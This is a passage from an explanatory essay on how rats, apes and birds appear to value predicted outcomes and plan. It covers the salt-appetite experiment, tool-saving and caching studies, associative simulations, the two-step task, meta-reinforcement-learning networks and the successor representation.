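Storing a separate value for each bodily state wouldn't help. The rat had never seen the lever while short of sodium, so the lever's value in that state would still be at its starting point, normally zero.

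Having a model of the environment isn't enough either. In a 2020 post, Steve Byrnes notes that the result rules out any system, including MuZero, that learns about rewards only by observing past ones. Such a system might correctly predict that salt follows the lever, but it could judge that outcome only by its past experiences of salt, which were all bad.

### Predicting the taste and judging it afresh

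Dayan and Berridge propose that classical conditioning can be model-based. In its simplest form, their idea is that the value of a cue depends on the outcome it predicts and on the body's present state, m:

V(cue, m) = Σ P(outcome | cue) × r(outcome, m)

P is the probability that the outcome follows the cue, and r is what the outcome is worth in state m. During training, the rat learns that salt follows one lever. When the rat becomes short of sodium, r for salt turns positive, and so does the value of that lever. The other levers don't predict salt, so their values stay the same.

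It is hard to explain where the new r comes from. Robinson and Berridge argue that the rats must have remembered the sensation of saltiness separately from how unpleasant it was. Something other than experience of tasting salt in this state must then have made saltiness attractive. Dayan and Berridge say nobody has yet worked out a full algorithm for this.

The prediction might be simple. Dayan and Berridge discuss Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution, in which a cue activates some of the brain's sensory response to the outcome and so takes on some of the outcome's appeal. This requires no search through possible futures. It may not require the neocortex either, since Wirsig and Grill found in 1982 that rats without one could still revalue what they had learned when they developed a salt appetite.

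Dayan and Berridge also reinterpret some apparent habits in terms of predicted outcomes. They suggest that after long training, a rat's representation of the outcome may lose detail, so that it expects "tasty food" instead of a particular food. If that food is then made unpleasant, the rat might respond as before, even though it still expects an outcome. If so, a response that survives devaluation is weaker evidence for cached values than it seems. But this idea might be able to explain any result, so testing it requires independent evidence of what the rat expects.

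### Adjusting a stored value with a signal from the body

Zhang and colleagues had earlier tried to keep the cached value and adjust it with a signal, κ, that reflects the body's current state. When κ is 1, the cue keeps its learned value. An appetite raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. One version of the model multiplies the reward associated with the cue by κ, and the other adds log κ to that reward.

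The multiplying version can't turn a negative value positive, because κ is always above zero. Suppose the salt lever has a learned value of −1.25, which is about where Zhang and colleagues' simulated salt training ends. The table shows what happens when κ rises to 5, if the signal acts on all three levers:

| Lever | Learned value | Multiplied by κ | With log κ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | −1.25 | −6.25 | 0.36 |
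| Control | 0 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Sugar | 1.25 | 6.25 | 2.86 |

Multiplication makes the salt lever five times as repulsive. Addition makes it attractive, provided κ is more than about 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues also considered multiplying the outcomes' values by a negative number, but this would reverse their order. If three salt solutions were worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 would make the most disgusting one the best. Adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest solution remains the best. They think adding a constant is closer to real reversals of taste.

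The additive version therefore passes the basic test. But the table also shows that if the signal acted on every lever, the control lever would become more attractive than the salt lever, whereas the rats continued to ignore the control lever. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts on the cues for its own reward. But then the brain has to represent which cue predicts salt, and a cached value doesn't contain that information.

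Dayan and Berridge make this criticism themselves, although Berridge co-authored the earlier model. They add that κ changes only the immediate reward, so the brain would have to separate that reward from everything expected later and know which situation comes next. This amounts to having a model. In their view, κ describes how the value changes but doesn't explain how the brain changes it.

### Separate stored values for each need

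Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, argue that a small extension of model-free learning is enough. Their learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water, and updates each one by its own prediction error. It then weights these values by the body's current needs:

V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the salt lever has a stored value of 1 for salt and 0 for everything else. If the weight for salt is −1 when the body has enough sodium, the lever is worth −1. If a shortage changes the weight to +1, the lever is immediately worth +1. The sugar lever's worth doesn't change because its stored value for salt is 0.

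This learner has no record of which state follows which, so it is model-free by the usual definition. But its values aren't cached in the strict sense, because each is stored with the type of reward it came from. It also needs a built-in list of reward types and a built-in rule for weighting them, including in bodily states the animal has never experienced.

The same design can't explain sensory preconditioning, because the rat links the two sounds before either has led to any kind of reward. The Dead Sea salt experiment is therefore good evidence that the rats' learning about the lever included something specific to salt, but much weaker evidence that they had a general model of which events follow which.

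### Learned predictions and innate circuits

Byrnes thinks the rule "salt is good when the body lacks sodium" is innate. This would make evolutionary sense, because a shortage can kill an animal before it learns by trial and error. But the rule alone doesn't explain how an innate circuit could connect salt with a particular lever, which evolution could not have anticipated.

In 2020 he proposed that the brain learns to predict the taste of salt and sends this prediction to the innate circuit. He has since replaced that post with a revised account, which keeps this basic idea and works as follows:

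1. Each time the rat tastes salt, a learned predictor adjusts to whatever the rat was perceiving and thinking just before.
2. After training, the sight of the lever produces the signal that salt is about to arrive, whatever the state of the body.
3. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem combine this signal with information about the body's sodium. They make the rat's current idea unappealing when it has enough sodium and appealing when it has too little.

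The predictor resembles the separate stored value for salt in Millidge and colleagues' model. Byrnes adds that the brain also has a general predictor of how good or bad things will be, trained on past experience. This general predictor works more like an ordinary cached value and would still be negative for the salt lever.

He objects to calling the innate circuit "model-based" because it only contains a fixed response to a signal, whereas the cortex learns to predict what will happen in the world. Such a circuit lets an animal respond sensibly to a new need without working out why the outcome would help.

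Salt may be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that the taste of salt normally made dopamine neurons in rats less active, but made them more active when the rats were short of sodium. The researchers know of no other food that can be either a punishment or a reward depending on the body's needs.

### Thirsty rats that did not favour sugar water

Experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seem to contradict the salt result. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Later, they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and tested them with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, although sugar water would have been much more useful than dry pellets.

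Other rats had received free sugar water and pellets while thirsty, before they learned to use the lever and chain. In the test, these rats strongly favoured the lever. The same food and drink had no such effect on rats that received it while hungry. Dickinson and Balleine concluded that rats have to learn by experience how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state, and called this incentive learning.

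An apparent exception supports their explanation. In 1996, Shipley and Colwill found that even without this experience, thirsty rats favoured the lever if the sugar water was more dilute, and Dickinson and Balleine found the same. They suggest that weak sugar water tastes like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty.

One doubt about the salt experiment is that the rats might once have been slightly short of sodium and enjoyed slightly salty food. Byrnes considers this possible but not the most likely explanation. Even if this happened, the rats still had to connect the lever with salt to apply what they had learned.

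### Cues and actions

The results may differ because a predicted outcome affects an animal's responses to cues differently from how it affects the actions the animal performs to get something. The difference between salt and sugar water can't explain the results alone, because Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which rats with a new salt appetite didn't act to get salt until they had tasted it again.

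Other experiments seem to be counterexamples because salt appetite immediately increased lever pressing, but the rats may not have connected the lever to salt. In 1983, Dickinson and Nicholas gave rats both salt water and plain water. For some rats, pressing the lever produced the salt water and the plain water came free, and for others it was the other way round. When the researchers gave the rats a salt appetite, both groups pressed equally often. Rats pressed more if they had received more salt water during training, whether or not pressing had produced it. The box itself may have reminded them of salt and made them more eager to do something.

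Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain may use separate mechanisms to value cues and actions. Drugs that block dopamine receptors leave incentive learning intact but reduce the appeal of cues. Dayan and Berridge also consider a simpler explanation, based on Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory that the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain, the model-based one or the cached one. The values of cues and actions might both come from the same model, but a new bodily state makes the model's estimates less certain. For actions, the rat must also estimate whether its own behaviour will produce the outcome. This extra uncertainty could leave cached values in control of its actions until it tastes the outcome again.

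### Near and distant outcomes

Byrnes thinks the key factor is how soon the animal expects the outcome. In his account, the predictions that innate circuits use fade quickly as more time and steps separate the animal from the outcome, while the general prediction of value fades more slowly. If the salt signal fell by half every second and the general value by a tenth, 3% of the salt signal and 59% of the general value would remain after five seconds. A distant outcome could therefore still motivate the rat, but only through a value learned in an earlier bodily state.

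The best evidence for this comes from an experiment Balleine reported in 1992. After pressing the lever, rats had to push open a flap to reach the food in a tray called the magazine. Rats trained while hungry and tested when full kept pressing the lever often but rarely entered the magazine. Rats trained when full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but entered the magazine often. None of these rats had eaten the food in the new state before, so hunger immediately affected entering the magazine, the last step before eating, but not pressing the lever.

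Opening a flap is as much an action as pressing a lever, so a simple division between cues and actions doesn't explain this. The smell of food at the flap might explain it, but when Balleine and colleagues tested sequences of actions more systematically in 1995, they again found that incentive learning mattered less for the action closest to the food.

Dickinson has described having a similar experience. In Sicily, he ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for watermelon. He felt nauseous only when he got close enough to see the melons. This is just an anecdote, but it illustrates how a person can seek something that repulses them only when they get near it.

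The salt experiment itself is a problem for the idea that timing is what matters, because the lever appeared eight seconds before the salt arrived. Byrnes replies that the lever and sound stayed the same throughout that time, so the rat could respond to their first appearance much as it responded to the moment just before the salt. Pressing a lever and walking to a magazine are less alike than those two moments.

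The evidence doesn't rule out a difference between cues and actions, since rats may approach the magazine partly because it is a cue for food. Researchers could test the two explanations by having rats press a lever that immediately squirts salt into their mouths. If timing explains the results, a new salt appetite should immediately make the rats press more, but only if pressing had produced the salt. If all actions require incentive learning, the new appetite should not immediately increase pressing.

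### Is approaching the lever a plan?

Byrnes described the rats' approach to the lever as a foresighted plan, but he later pointed out that nibbling it was pointless. The lever wasn't salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. During training, salt had arrived many times while the rats stayed as far from the lever as they could, so they had plenty of evidence that they didn't need to touch it.

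A plan isn't needed to explain why the rats approached the salt lever, because animals often approach and handle cues for things they want. The rats might have been planning, with the false belief that gnawing the lever would bring salt. But they also nibbled the sugar lever throughout training, although the sugar came whether or not they did. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have approached the sugar lever even if doing so had reduced the sugar they received.

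Approaching the salt lever isn't planning as Bush and colleagues define it, because nothing in the experiment indicates that the rats compared the expected outcomes of approaching the lever and staying away. The rats do seem to have had an internal representation of salt, since the lever that predicted salt attracted them only when their bodies needed it.

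## Tests of planning for future needs in apes and birds

The rats approached the salt lever because their bodies needed salt at that moment. People can also prepare for needs they don't yet have, for example by packing lunch straight after a big breakfast. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can do this, because other animals can't set aside their present motivation and act on a future one.

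Experimenters testing the hypothesis have to exclude simpler reasons for preparing. The animal might be acting on a present need such as hunger, repeating an action that has brought it reward before, or following an instinct. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley point out in *Instinct vs. Insight* that a young squirrel stores food even if it has never experienced a winter.

### Apes that saved tools

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested bonobos and orangutans in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They first taught the apes to get grapes out of a container by pushing a plastic pipe into a slot. They then blocked the container with a clear panel and let each ape choose from the pipe and three useless objects. The ape went to another room, and the researchers removed the objects it had left behind. When they let the ape return an hour later, the panel was gone. The ape could get the grapes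 only if it had taken the pipe to the other room and brought it back.

Science News' *Mental Leap* reports that three bonobos and three orangutans had 16 attempts each. They averaged seven successes, with individual scores ranging from 2 to 15. The best bonobo and the best orangutan then faced a 14-hour delay. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, the bonobo succeeded on eight of 12 attempts and the orangutan on more than half of hers. In a third experiment, apes saved a hook for reaching a bottle of juice, even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose the hook.

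Mulcahy and Call ran a fourth experiment to check whether the apes had simply associated carrying the tool with food. An ape that brought the hook back received a reward without having to use the hook. The apes seldom brought it back, so the researchers concluded that the apes in the earlier experiments had saved tools because they would need them later.

Daniel Povinelli, who studied ape cognition at the University of Louisiana, was not convinced. He told Science News that the apes had been trained with the pipe and had no experience with the other objects. Most of the apes didn't bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were gradually associating it with grapes.

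### Jays that stored breakfast

In 2007, Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues tested western scrub jays, which hide spare food and recover it later. Live Science's *Birds, Like Humans, Can Plan Ahead* reports that eight jays alternated between two compartments each morning for six days. One compartment always had breakfast and the other never did. In the evenings the jays ate powdered pine nuts. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* explains that they couldn't store the powder. The jays therefore couldn't learn during training that storing food in either compartment would be useful.

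The researchers then gave the jays whole pine nuts on a single evening. Most of the nuts they stored went into the compartment without breakfast. The jays might have done this because they associated that compartment with hunger, but a second experiment makes this less likely. Science News' *Bird Plans* reports that one compartment had peanuts in the morning and the other had kibble, so the birds went hungry in neither. When the jays could store both foods, they put more of each food in the compartment that had lacked it.

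Earlier reward is a less plausible explanation for these results than for the ape results, because the jays had never recovered food they had stored in these compartments. The main doubt is whether the results are evidence of planning in general. Jays depend on stored food, and a bird with an inherited tendency to spread different foods around might store them in the same way without anticipating breakfast.

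### Ravens that chose a stone or a bottle cap

Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), tested five hand-raised ravens on tool use and bartering because storing food should not have prepared them for either task. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild.

The ravens learned to open a box of food by dropping a stone into it, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They had five training trials with the stone and 35 with the cap. They also learned that the other objects in the test did not open the box. Before the first test, the researchers showed the ravens the box when the birds had no stone, or had a person ask for a cap when the birds had none. An hour later, in another place, the ravens chose from a tray holding the useful object and three useless ones. The box or the person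 appeared 15 minutes later.

In later experiments the wait was 17 hours, or the tray also contained a small piece of food. The ravens always took this food when the tray had no stone or cap. The table gives the share of choices in which they took the useful object:

| Wait before using the object | Food on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% |
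| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% |
| None | Yes | 100% | 100% |

Each raven did the stone task, the cap task or both, which gave eight first trials. The raven chose the useful object in all eight and went on to use it in six. The chance of guessing right all eight times is about 1 in 65,000.

### Did training make the objects valuable?

Jonathan Redshaw, a psychologist who studies foresight, told Scientific American that the ability to plan flexibly may have evolved at least twice. Later in 2017, he, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf asked whether there was a simpler explanation. The ravens had received food for using stones and caps, so these objects might have become rewarding in themselves. If so, a raven would pick a cap from the tray because it liked caps, without thinking about using it 15 minutes later.

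This objection also applies to the first-trial results, which rule out guessing, because those trials came after the training. Osvath and Tomas Persson had conceded a similar point about apes that saved tokens for exchange. In their 2013 paper *Great apes can defer exchange*, they wrote that the apes may have picked the token because training had heavily reinforced it, and exchanged it later because they had separately learned to do so.

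The effect of the delay is Kabadayi and Osvath's best evidence against this explanation. If a cap had a fixed value of its own, ravens should choose it over the food equally often whether the exchange comes immediately or after 15 minutes, but they chose it much more often when there was no wait.

### A simulated learner without foresight

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested the simpler explanation by simulating both studies. His learner stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of a particular behaviour B in response to a stimulus S. The other, w, is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. When behaviour B leads from S to a new stimulus S′, the two change by

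Δv(S, B) = α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B) ]

Δw(S) = α [ u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S) ]

Here u is the inborn value of a stimulus, which is positive for food, and α is the learning rate. The first rule resembles the Rescorla-Wagner rule applied to behaviours. Under the second rule, a stimulus that leads to food can become rewarding, and then so can a stimulus that leads to that one.

Lind set the learning rate to 0.2 and the value of the good food to 6. If the cap and the person both start with w = 0, and we ignore the small penalty he gave each behaviour, the person's value rises to 1.2 on the first training trial. The cap gains nothing on that trial because the person had no value when the raven picked the cap up. On the second trial the cap gains a fifth of 1.2, or 0.24. After 35 successful trials the cap is worth 5.98, almost as much as the food.

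The learner chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to exp(βv), where v is the behaviour's value and β determines how strongly the learner favours higher values. Lind used β = 1 and valued the small food reward at 2, so if taking the cap is worth 5.98, the learner takes it instead of the food about 98% of the time. It gives up an immediate reward for a later one that it does not represent.

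This learner can handle the delay without remembering why it took the cap, because its stored values last and seeing the person again is enough to prompt the exchange.

### How well the simulation matches the animals

Lind ran 500 simulated animals through approximately the same trials as the real animals. The simulated animals preferred the useful objects in both studies, and the simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments. He attributes the difference partly to the ravens' having been trained with the useless objects, unlike the apes. A learner with only the first rule failed because picking up a tool brings no immediate food. Taking the tool never became valuable, and this learner increasingly chose the small food reward instead.

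The simulation may also explain the effect of delay. With a delay, a raven picked up the object twice for each reward, once from the tray and again when it could use the object. Without a delay, every choice could lead straight to food. The object's acquired value can therefore change between experiments, which Kabadayi and Osvath's argument about intrinsic value doesn't account for.

However, this explanation requires some learning, and the ravens made no mistakes even at the start of the experiment without a wait. If each had kept choosing at its earlier rate, the chance of all of them taking the useful object would have been about 10% for the first trial and about 1% for the first two trials together. They had practised in the 17-hour experiment in between, and they had just walked past the box or the person on the way to the tray, which could have prompted a learned response. Their immediate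 success therefore doesn't prove foresight, but Lind's account of the reward schedule may not be enough to explain it.

The simulation matched other results less closely. It underestimated how often the ravens succeeded with the stone, and how much less often they chose the cap when food was on the tray and they had to wait. The worst match was to Mulcahy and Call's fourth experiment, where the apes returned with the tool in only 2 of 16 attempts, fewer than in the simulation. Lind notes that a higher cost for the behaviour would reduce the gap. He adds that two of the four apes never attempted the problem, which makes the result hard to interpret.

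Lind also had to assume a good deal. His simulated animals started with everyday skills, such as holding objects and moving between rooms, and with equal preferences for all the objects. He assumed five unrewarded experiences with the useless objects because the raven study didn't give a number. The simulated apes could take an object, use the tool or do nothing, so the model leaves out the real apes' decision to carry the tool back from the waiting room.

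The paper concludes that these two studies do not rule out an associative explanation. The title of Stockholm University's press release, *Great apes and ravens plan without thinking*, overstates this conclusion, because a simulation can show that a mechanism can produce the behaviour but not that the animals use it.

In a 2018 reply to Redshaw and colleagues, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently sense, in a domain for which it has no predisposition. Lind points out that his learner meets this definition. It doesn't meet the definition Bush and colleagues use for networks, because it predicts only the value of the next stimulus, not what will happen.

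### Later experiments and models

*New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which crows needed one tool to get another. The crows couldn't see the other stages of the problem from where they were, so they had to remember where each tool and box was. The researchers concluded that crows can plan several actions ahead.

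*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) addressed the objection to the raven study more directly. Suddendorf and Taylor, who had criticised that study, were among the researchers. The crows saw a baited apparatus, then chose from several objects before they could reach the apparatus. They picked the tool that fitted it and ignored tools that had been useful for others. A general liking for rewarded objects can't explain this. The crows might still have learned to take a particular tool whenever they saw a particular apparatus, so the result is stronger evidence that they used information about the task than that they imagined using the tool.

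Lind's model doesn't cover birds that store food. But in 2023, Brea, Clayton and Gerstner reported that a reinforcement learning model with memories and changing needs, but no ability to imagine the future, could account for the results of 28 experiments with these birds. Clayton had worked on the original jay study.

Some animals that seem to think ahead also fail at apparently easy tasks. Suddendorf and colleagues describe two dolphins that learned to drop a weight into a box and then poke a stick inside within about 15 seconds. When the experimenters put the stick more than 80 feet away, the dolphins always dropped the weight before fetching the stick, arrived too late, and eventually gave up.

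### Are associative and cognitive explanations rivals?

Psychologists who prefer associative explanations often appeal to Morgan's canon, the principle that we should not attribute behaviour to a higher mental process if a lower one can explain it. Conwy Lloyd Morgan published it in 1894. The best case for preferring associative explanations is that we already know associative learning is widespread. If it is enough to produce the behaviour, the experiment gives us no reason to add another process.

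Morgan's canon is a rule about when to accept a claim, and it doesn't make the simpler explanation more likely to be true. Morgan later added that the canon does not rule out a higher process if there is independent evidence that the animal has it. Devaluation tests are good evidence that rats represent outcomes, so it would be odd to treat the same ability as an extravagant assumption about ravens.

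Cecilia Heyes defended associative explanations in 2012 without relying on the canon. She criticised researchers who overlook associative learning when explaining complex behaviour, and those who assume that an associative explanation is automatically better. She argued that both sides have to state their explanations precisely enough to make different predictions, then test those predictions. Lind's simulation partly meets this standard, because anyone can check where its predictions fail.

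The two labels also overlap. Some psychologists explain goal-directed action by associations between a response and its outcome. In their account, thinking of the response brings the outcome to mind, and the animal acts if it currently wants that outcome. This theory is associative but much closer to Tolman's view than to Thorndike's. Lind's learner is associative in a narrower sense, because it stores values but not outcomes. His comparison with artificial intelligence blurs this difference, since the Go, chess and shogi programs he cites as examples of associative learning also searched through possible moves.

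A more useful question is what the animal stores. Researchers could investigate this with a devaluation test, in which ravens learn to exchange two tokens for different foods and one food is then made less appealing. Lind's learner would choose between the tokens as before, while a raven that knew which food each token brought should avoid the token for the devalued food.

### Whether rats reason about causes

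Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light preceded a tone and that the same light preceded food. If the light causes both, then hearing the tone suggests that the light has come on and that food may be available. But a rat that produces the tone itself has no reason to expect food. Blaisdell and colleagues claimed in 2006 that rats can make this distinction and that associative theories of the time couldn't explain it.

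The researchers gave the rats a new lever. For some rats, pressing it produced the tone, while others heard the tone without causing it. The rats that had produced the tone looked for food less than the others. Other rats had learned a chain in which the tone led to the light and the light led to food. These rats looked for food about equally often whether or not they had produced the tone, as they should if they thought the tone caused the light.

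Dominic Dwyer and colleagues argued in 2009 that pressing the lever might interfere with going to the food tray. The best reply is that rats in the chain group also pressed the lever, so interference alone should have affected them too. The strength of this reply depends on how reliable the difference between the groups is.

In *Can Rats Reason?* (2015), Savanah objects more generally that the claim of reasoning is important enough to put the burden of proof on those who make it. He argues that behaviour isn't sufficient evidence of reasoning if another process can explain it. He uses "reasoning" to mean conscious inference that requires concepts, which is a much higher standard than having a model of what leads to what.

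Savanah also suggests that if a computer can reproduce an animal's responses without reasoning, the animal may not be reasoning either. This is a fair warning, but its relevance depends on how the program works. A computer can also predict the consequences of several actions and compare them, and an animal that did the same would be planning in the sense used here. Even if Blaisdell's rats inferred the cause of the tone, they only had to decide whether food was likely, so the experiment is evidence about their model of events and not about whether they compare courses of action.

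## Simulated learners that pass tests meant to detect a model

Lind's simulated ravens took the useful object without representing what it would bring them. Other simulations raise a similar doubt about the two-step task, which psychologists designed to distinguish model-based from model-free choices.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment usually tests only once per subject whether behaviour follows the value of an outcome. *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that tests much the same thing on every trial.

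The person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to one second stage, *a*, on 70% of trials and to another, *b*, on the other 30%, and B does the reverse. In each second stage the person chooses between two more symbols and wins money or nothing. The chance of winning differs between these four symbols and drifts slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

The most informative trials are wins that follow a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition, and wins there. A model-free learner credits A and tends to choose it again. A model-based learner credits *b* and tends to switch to B, because B usually leads to *b*.

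For example, let every value start at 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.5. The model-free value of A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5. The model-based learner instead raises the value of *b* to 0.75 and works out the value of each first choice:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The table shows what each learner tends to do next after choosing A:

| Transition and result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
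|---|---|---|
| Common, win | Repeats A | Repeats A |
| Rare, win | Repeats A | Switches to B |
| Common, no win | Switches to B | Switches to B |
| Rare, no win | Switches to B | Repeats A |

The model-free learner's choice depends only on whether it won, while the model-based learner's choice depends on the combination of whether it won and which transition occurred, which statisticians call an interaction.

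Researchers can measure both effects in the same person, which helps explain why this pattern became the standard measure of model-based control. A devaluation test can't separate the two effects. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, point out that an action may survive devaluation either because the habit is strong or because goal-directed control is weak.

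### The original human result

The 17 participants in Daw and colleagues' study each completed 201 trials. The experimenters had told them that each first-stage symbol led mainly to one second stage and that this would not change, but had not told them which symbol led to which stage.

As a group, the participants repeated a choice more often after a win, and the transition also affected their choices. The effect of winning was reliably positive in 14 people, and the interaction between winning and the transition was reliably positive in 10. Seven people showed both.

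Daw and colleagues then fitted a hybrid learner that calculates model-free and model-based values separately and takes a weighted average. The median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones. The hybrid explained the group's choices better than either learner alone.

The interaction rules out a learner that only repeats whatever was just rewarded. But the weights are meaningful only if people's choices come from some mixture of these two learners, and other learners can produce the same pattern.

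### Learning a rule from the last result

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, first noticed that planning brings little benefit in the original task. Their simulated model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and their model-free learner on 55.8%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. People may accept this, but animals often stop trying when a complicated strategy brings so little reward.

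Akam and colleagues therefore simulated a simpler task with clearer differences. The common transition happened on 80% of trials, and there was no choice at the second stage. One second-stage state gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials. The model-based learner was now rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

However, an ordinary model-free learner also showed the model-based pattern in this version. Suppose *a* is currently the better stage. If the learner chooses A, there is an 80% chance that it will either win after a common transition or fail to win after a rare one. If it chooses B, the chance is 20%. Trials with either of these outcomes are therefore mostly ones where the learner chose A. It usually chooses A when it already strongly prefers it, so it will probably choose A again anyway.

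Researchers can correct for this by including in the analysis whether each choice was the better one. Akam and colleagues found the problem so slight in the original task that they don't think it affects the published human results.

Some other learners pass even the corrected test. The reward-as-cue learner uses ordinary model-free learning but treats the choice between A and B as four separate situations, according to which stage it last reached and whether it won there. With practice it learns a fixed rule:

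- after a win in *a* or no win in *b*, choose A;
- after a win in *b* or no win in *a*, choose B.

After choosing A, landing in *b* and getting a reward, this learner switches to B, as a model-based learner would. Yet it stores nothing about where A and B lead. It has four stimulus-response habits, which work because a stage that has just given a reward is likely to be the better one for a while.

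An experimenter can distinguish this learner from a model-based one by testing whether results from before the last trial affect its choices. Its choices depend only on the last result, whereas a model-based learner's values also depend on several earlier results.

That check doesn't work on Akam and colleagues' latent-state learner, which tracks how likely each stage is to be the good one now. If the two are equally likely at first, a win in *a* raises the probability for *a* to 80%, and a second win there raises it to about 94%. The learner then follows a fixed rule, choosing A if *a* is probably good and B if *b* is. It wins about as often as the model-based learner, and its choices look very similar.

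This learner is a weaker challenge in one respect, because its designers supplied the two hidden states and the rule, so the simulation doesn't show that model-free training would discover them. Akam and colleagues could still identify the latent-state learner by testing which model best fitted its choices, but they used 100,000 simulated trials, and a typical human participant completes only about 200.

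Akam and colleagues think such shortcuts are unlikely to explain most human results, since people practise little and experimenters usually explain the task to them. Animals train for much longer, so they have more opportunity to find these regularities.

### A network that learns how to learn

In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues showed that model-free training can produce model-based behaviour without a designer supplying the strategy. They trained a recurrent network, which carries activity over from each step to the next. At each step, the network received its current observation, its last action and the reward that followed. The training rule was of the same general kind as the DRC's, and the network had no component trained to predict what would happen next.

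The network was trained on a version of the two-step task for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. The transitions stayed the same, but the good and bad second stages had a 2.5% chance of swapping before each trial. The researchers then fixed the network's weights and tested it on 300 more episodes.

The network's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn in the usual way, but it still adjusted its choices when the payoffs changed. It did this by keeping track of recent results in its activity. Training had produced a second learning procedure within the network, an effect Wang and colleagues call meta-reinforcement learning.

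The second procedure can differ greatly from the one that created it. In another task, where payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, the network learned faster during the volatile periods, as people do. Its learning rate was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train its weights.

On the two-step task, the trained network showed a purely model-based pattern, unlike Daw and colleagues' participants. Earlier trials influenced its choices, so it wasn't using the reward-as-cue rule. But the researchers could not rule out the latent-state strategy, which fitted its choices about as well as a model-based strategy did.

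The researchers therefore gave a larger network a harder problem, on a map of 32 places. The routes never changed, but before each episode they rearranged the rewards and showed the network the new arrangement. There were more than a billion possible arrangements, far more than the network could have seen in training. It had five time steps for computation before making its five moves.

It earned close to the maximum on new arrangements and did better than an agent that always took the shortest path to the largest reward. Its estimate of future reward became more accurate during the five steps before it moved.

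This result is much stronger evidence of model-based computation than the two-step pattern, because a rule that tracks which of two stages recently gave a reward can't find a good route through a new arrangement of 32 rewards. But the experiment used the same routes in training and testing, so it doesn't show whether the network could adjust to a blocked path. It also didn't include interventions like those on the DRC.

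### Storing expected visits

The successor representation, which Menezes and colleagues used to simulate latent learning, also adjusts quickly to new rewards. Peter Dayan introduced it in 1993. If the matrix T contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, given how the learner usually behaves, the expected future visits that the learner stores are

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

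Here I counts the present state, γT the next one, γ²T² the one after that, and so on. To get the value of every state, the learner multiplies M by the list of rewards, r:

V = M r

Suppose a rat always walks from a hall into a corridor and then into a room with pellets worth 4. If γ is 0.9, it stores these expected visits:

| Starting from | Hall | Corridor | Food room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
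| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Food room | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The hall is worth 0.81 × 4, or 3.24. If the pellets become worthless to the rat while it is in its home cage, the reward in the food room drops to 0, and so does the value of the hall, without the rat having to walk the route again. A cached value would have stayed at 3.24.

Now suppose the pellets are still good, but the experimenter locks the door between the corridor and the food room. The rat starts in the corridor and tries the door until it learns that the corridor no longer leads to food. This changes the corridor's row to 0, 1, 0. The hall's row still contains the 0.81, because the rat hasn't walked from the hall since the door was locked. So it still values the hall at 3.24, although it can't reach food from there. A model-based learner would combine the link from hall to corridor with the locked door and value the hall at 0.

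*Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that temporal-difference learning, a model-free method, can learn M. After each step, the learner moves M's row for the state it has left towards one visit to that state plus γ times the row for the state it has reached. The prediction errors are like those in Q-learning, but the predictions are of visits instead of reward.

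An observer could calculate T from an exact M, since T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. The learner never does this, so it is another example of encoding a model without using it.

A successor representation passes most of the tests in which only the rewards change. In Akam and colleagues' simpler task, it learns that choosing A should lead to *a* on 80% of trials and *b* on 20%. These are the transition probabilities, so weighting the values of *a* and *b* by them gives the same preference between A and B as a model would.

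The successor representation, M, has a weakness even when the routes stay the same. It describes where the learner's usual behaviour leads, but new rewards may call for different behaviour. On the map of 32 places, Wang and colleagues' network earned more reward than an agent that used a successor representation.

### Changing rewards and changing sequences

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people have the same trouble with changed routes. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the design:

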